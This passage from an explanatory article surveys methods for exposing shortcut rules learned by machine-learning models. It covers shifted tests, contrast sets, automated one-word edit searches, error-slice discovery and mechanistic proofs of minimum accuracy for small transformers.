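| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole shifted test and −0.60 on the selected 77%.

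A search through so many possible selections might find a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers selected the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation remained negative even when the two sets used different kinds of network. Randomly selected examples kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. However, the second set of models classified the same examples that the search had selected, so these checks don't show what share of new images would follow the pattern.

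It is also hard to say what the selected examples have in common. Among the chest X-rays, 68% of the selected images had a label for less common conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of the full set. That difference is statistically significant, but a hospital could not use it to identify which patients are at risk. The researchers asked AI models to describe the selections from other datasets and did not get consistent answers.

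MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support a weaker claim, because a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so the best model on average need not be the worst on the selected examples. The researchers may also have become more cautious. In one version of their abstract, they say the upward line is "often" an artifact of pooling, while in the version published in the conference proceedings, Salaudeen and colleagues say it "can be" one.

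The two findings are compatible. Miller's lines can help a developer predict which of several models will do best on average at a new hospital, but they don't show whether that model will do best for most patients there, or what rule it follows.

Estimating accuracy on shifted data without labels does not solve the problem either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for doing this and found that they failed when the groups in the data involved strong spurious correlations, but worked better when the groups were ordinary object categories.

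A shortcut can also work on test data from a new source. For example, a model that identifies collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them can still score well at a new hospital if that hospital uses drains too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in question answering by comparing the results of such tests with known failures of existing models.

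### Which kind of test exposed each rule

D'Amour and colleagues describe two kinds of stress test besides shifted tests. A stratified test reports accuracy separately for each group, and a contrastive test changes individual inputs and compares the model's answers before and after. The table applies these terms to the earlier cases and also includes analysis of a network's internal workings.

| Case | Kind of test | What the researchers changed or compared |
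|---|---|---|
| Stars and moons | Shifted | Position of the shapes |
| Addition | Internal analysis | Ablated parts, then tried sums that the analysis predicted would fail |
| Brackets | Internal analysis | Activity swapped between strings (causal scrubbing) |
| Logic puzzles | Shifted | Method of generating the puzzles |
| Lines and slabs, joined images | Contrastive | One feature randomised at a time |
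| Waterbirds | Stratified | Combinations of bird and background |
| Pneumonia | Shifted | Hospital, and pneumonia rates in training |
| COVID-19 | Shifted, then contrastive | Source of the images, then markers swapped between X-rays |
| Collapsed lungs | Stratified | Patients with and without drains |
| Sentence inference | Shifted and stratified | New sentences, split by the correct answer |
| CoinRun | Shifted | Position of the coin |
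| Needless web searches | Contrastive | Same problem with and without the cue |

In most of these cases, the researchers had planted the cue or already suspected it. The main exceptions are the addition case, where the internal analysis revealed the rule, and the collapsed lung case, where a radiologist noticed a pattern in the errors. Other tests depend less on guessing the right cue in advance.

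### Small edits by experts

An expert makes a contrast set by slightly editing a test example, usually so that the correct answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines such a set as a sample of labelled inputs within a small distance of the original. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right.

The editor needs to know what determines the correct answer, but not which shortcut the model uses. For example, replacing a star with a moon in the same place would expose the position rule even if nobody had thought about position, because the network would give the same answer for both images.

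Scoring whole sets also distinguishes a model that follows a wrong rule from one that guesses. Suppose each set is a pair of inputs with opposite answers. A model that ignores the edited feature gives the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, and its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both right, is 0%. A model that guesses also has an accuracy of 50%, but its consistency is 25%.

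Experts have to write the edits and determine the correct answers, which limits the number of sets. A failure shows that the model ignored something important, but not what it used instead. The edits can also introduce a new cue. If editors usually reverse the meaning of a sentence by adding "not", a model could get many edited sentences right by responding to that word alone.

### Automated search for failing inputs

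Computers can try far more edits than experts can. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a method from MIT that alters a sentence a classifier has already labelled, then asks a language model whether the meaning has stayed the same. If the meaning is the same but the classifier's label changes, at least one of the two labels must be wrong.

In most of the failures, the two sentences differed by only one word. In some applications, about 30 of the system's 30,000 words (0.1%) accounted for almost half of the changed labels. These words are good candidates for cues that the classifier relies on. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), the technical paper on this method, defines one measure of how well a classifier withstands one-word changes and another of how easily a given word changes the classifier's answers.

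The researchers also retrained classifiers on the failing sentences. In some tests, attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time against these classifiers, compared with 66% against classifiers defended by competing methods. In other tests, the difference was as small as 2%.

Unlike a larger random test, a search can find failures that the usual test distribution never produces. But it doesn't show how often those failures will occur in practice, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none. The results also depend on how well the language model detects changes in meaning. If it misses one, the search will count a correct change of label as a failure.

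A search restricted to edits that preserve meaning can also miss shortcuts that contrast sets would find. BERT treated "The doctor saw the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer saw the doctor" because the two sentences contain the same words. Swapping the doctor and the lawyer changes the meaning, so the search would exclude the edit that exposes the shortcut.

### Finding weak groups automatically

Other methods search existing test data for groups of examples, called slices, on which a model does badly. *Domino* (2022) defines a weak slice as a group on which performance is lower than on the remaining examples by more than a chosen margin. The group must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept an expert would recognise. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random collection of misclassified images has a high error rate, but its members are unlikely to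 have anything else in common.

These methods do not require anyone to guess which group the model handles badly, so they may help with hidden stratification, where one label covers several kinds of patient. But they need labelled examples that the model has not trained on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few training errors reveal little about how they generalise. The Waterbirds network, for example, classified every training image correctly.

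A discovered slice can also suggest the wrong explanation. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier work which found that models often do badly on the slice but not on the complete group it seems to represent. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 foggy photographs and the model gets 60 of them wrong. Its error rate in fog is 6%, which may be no higher than usual. But if a method finds a slice of 50 foggy photographs that includes 40 of those errors, fog will look like the cause.

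The way researchers score these methods may allow such mistakes. *Domino* counts a known weak group as found if a large enough share of the examples in a slice belong to it. This share is called precision. A slice with only a few foggy photographs could meet that standard without representing foggy photographs in general. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* therefore treats a discovered slice as a hypothesis. Its method finds all the examples that fit a given description, so a tester can measure the model's accuracy on the complete group.

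No method of this kind can find a group that is missing from the data. If the shortcut and the intended rule disagree on one in 10,000 examples, a test set of 30,000 would contain about three such cases, too few to stand out as a group.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

A network's weights determine its answer to every possible input, including inputs that no test contains. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) to prove minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers. Each had one layer with one attention head, and its task was to give the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

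The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 20, 19, 19, 19, the 20 therefore gets 3.4/6.4, or about 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 19s combined.

This analysis also revealed a possible weakness. On average, copying worked as expected for numbers from 7 upwards but was less reliable for smaller ones. Sequences in which all four numbers are below 7 make up (7/64)⁴, or about 0.014%, of the possible inputs (the paper gives 0.012%), so a random test of 1,000 sequences would have about an 87% chance of containing none of them. The models may still get many of these sequences right, but the analysis gives testers a reason to check them directly.

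There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so the researchers could prove each model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. The average was 99.92%. A shorter proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

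Even shorter proofs rely more heavily on the explanation of how the model works. They replace parts of the calculation with simpler approximations and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible, whereas causal scrubbing fills in the unexplained parts with activity from other inputs. The best of these shorter proofs guaranteed an average accuracy of only about 70%, although the models were just as accurate as before. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the aim as a guarantee that is both close to the true accuracy and quick to check. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length.

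A proven minimum accuracy is still a single figure. A guarantee of 95.3% would allow a wrong rule that fails on up to 4.7% of inputs, and it applies only to the distribution named in the proof, in which every sequence is equally likely. In this example, analyzing the weights revealed the suspicious sequences, which the guarantee alone would not have done.

Gross and three co-authors later extended the approach to networks that learn group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the models. These guarantees are strong evidence for the paper's explanation of those models, but not of the rest.

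Faster computers may not be enough to make proofs work for larger networks. An explanation always leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show otherwise. Even in a one-layer network with no MLP, when Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless.
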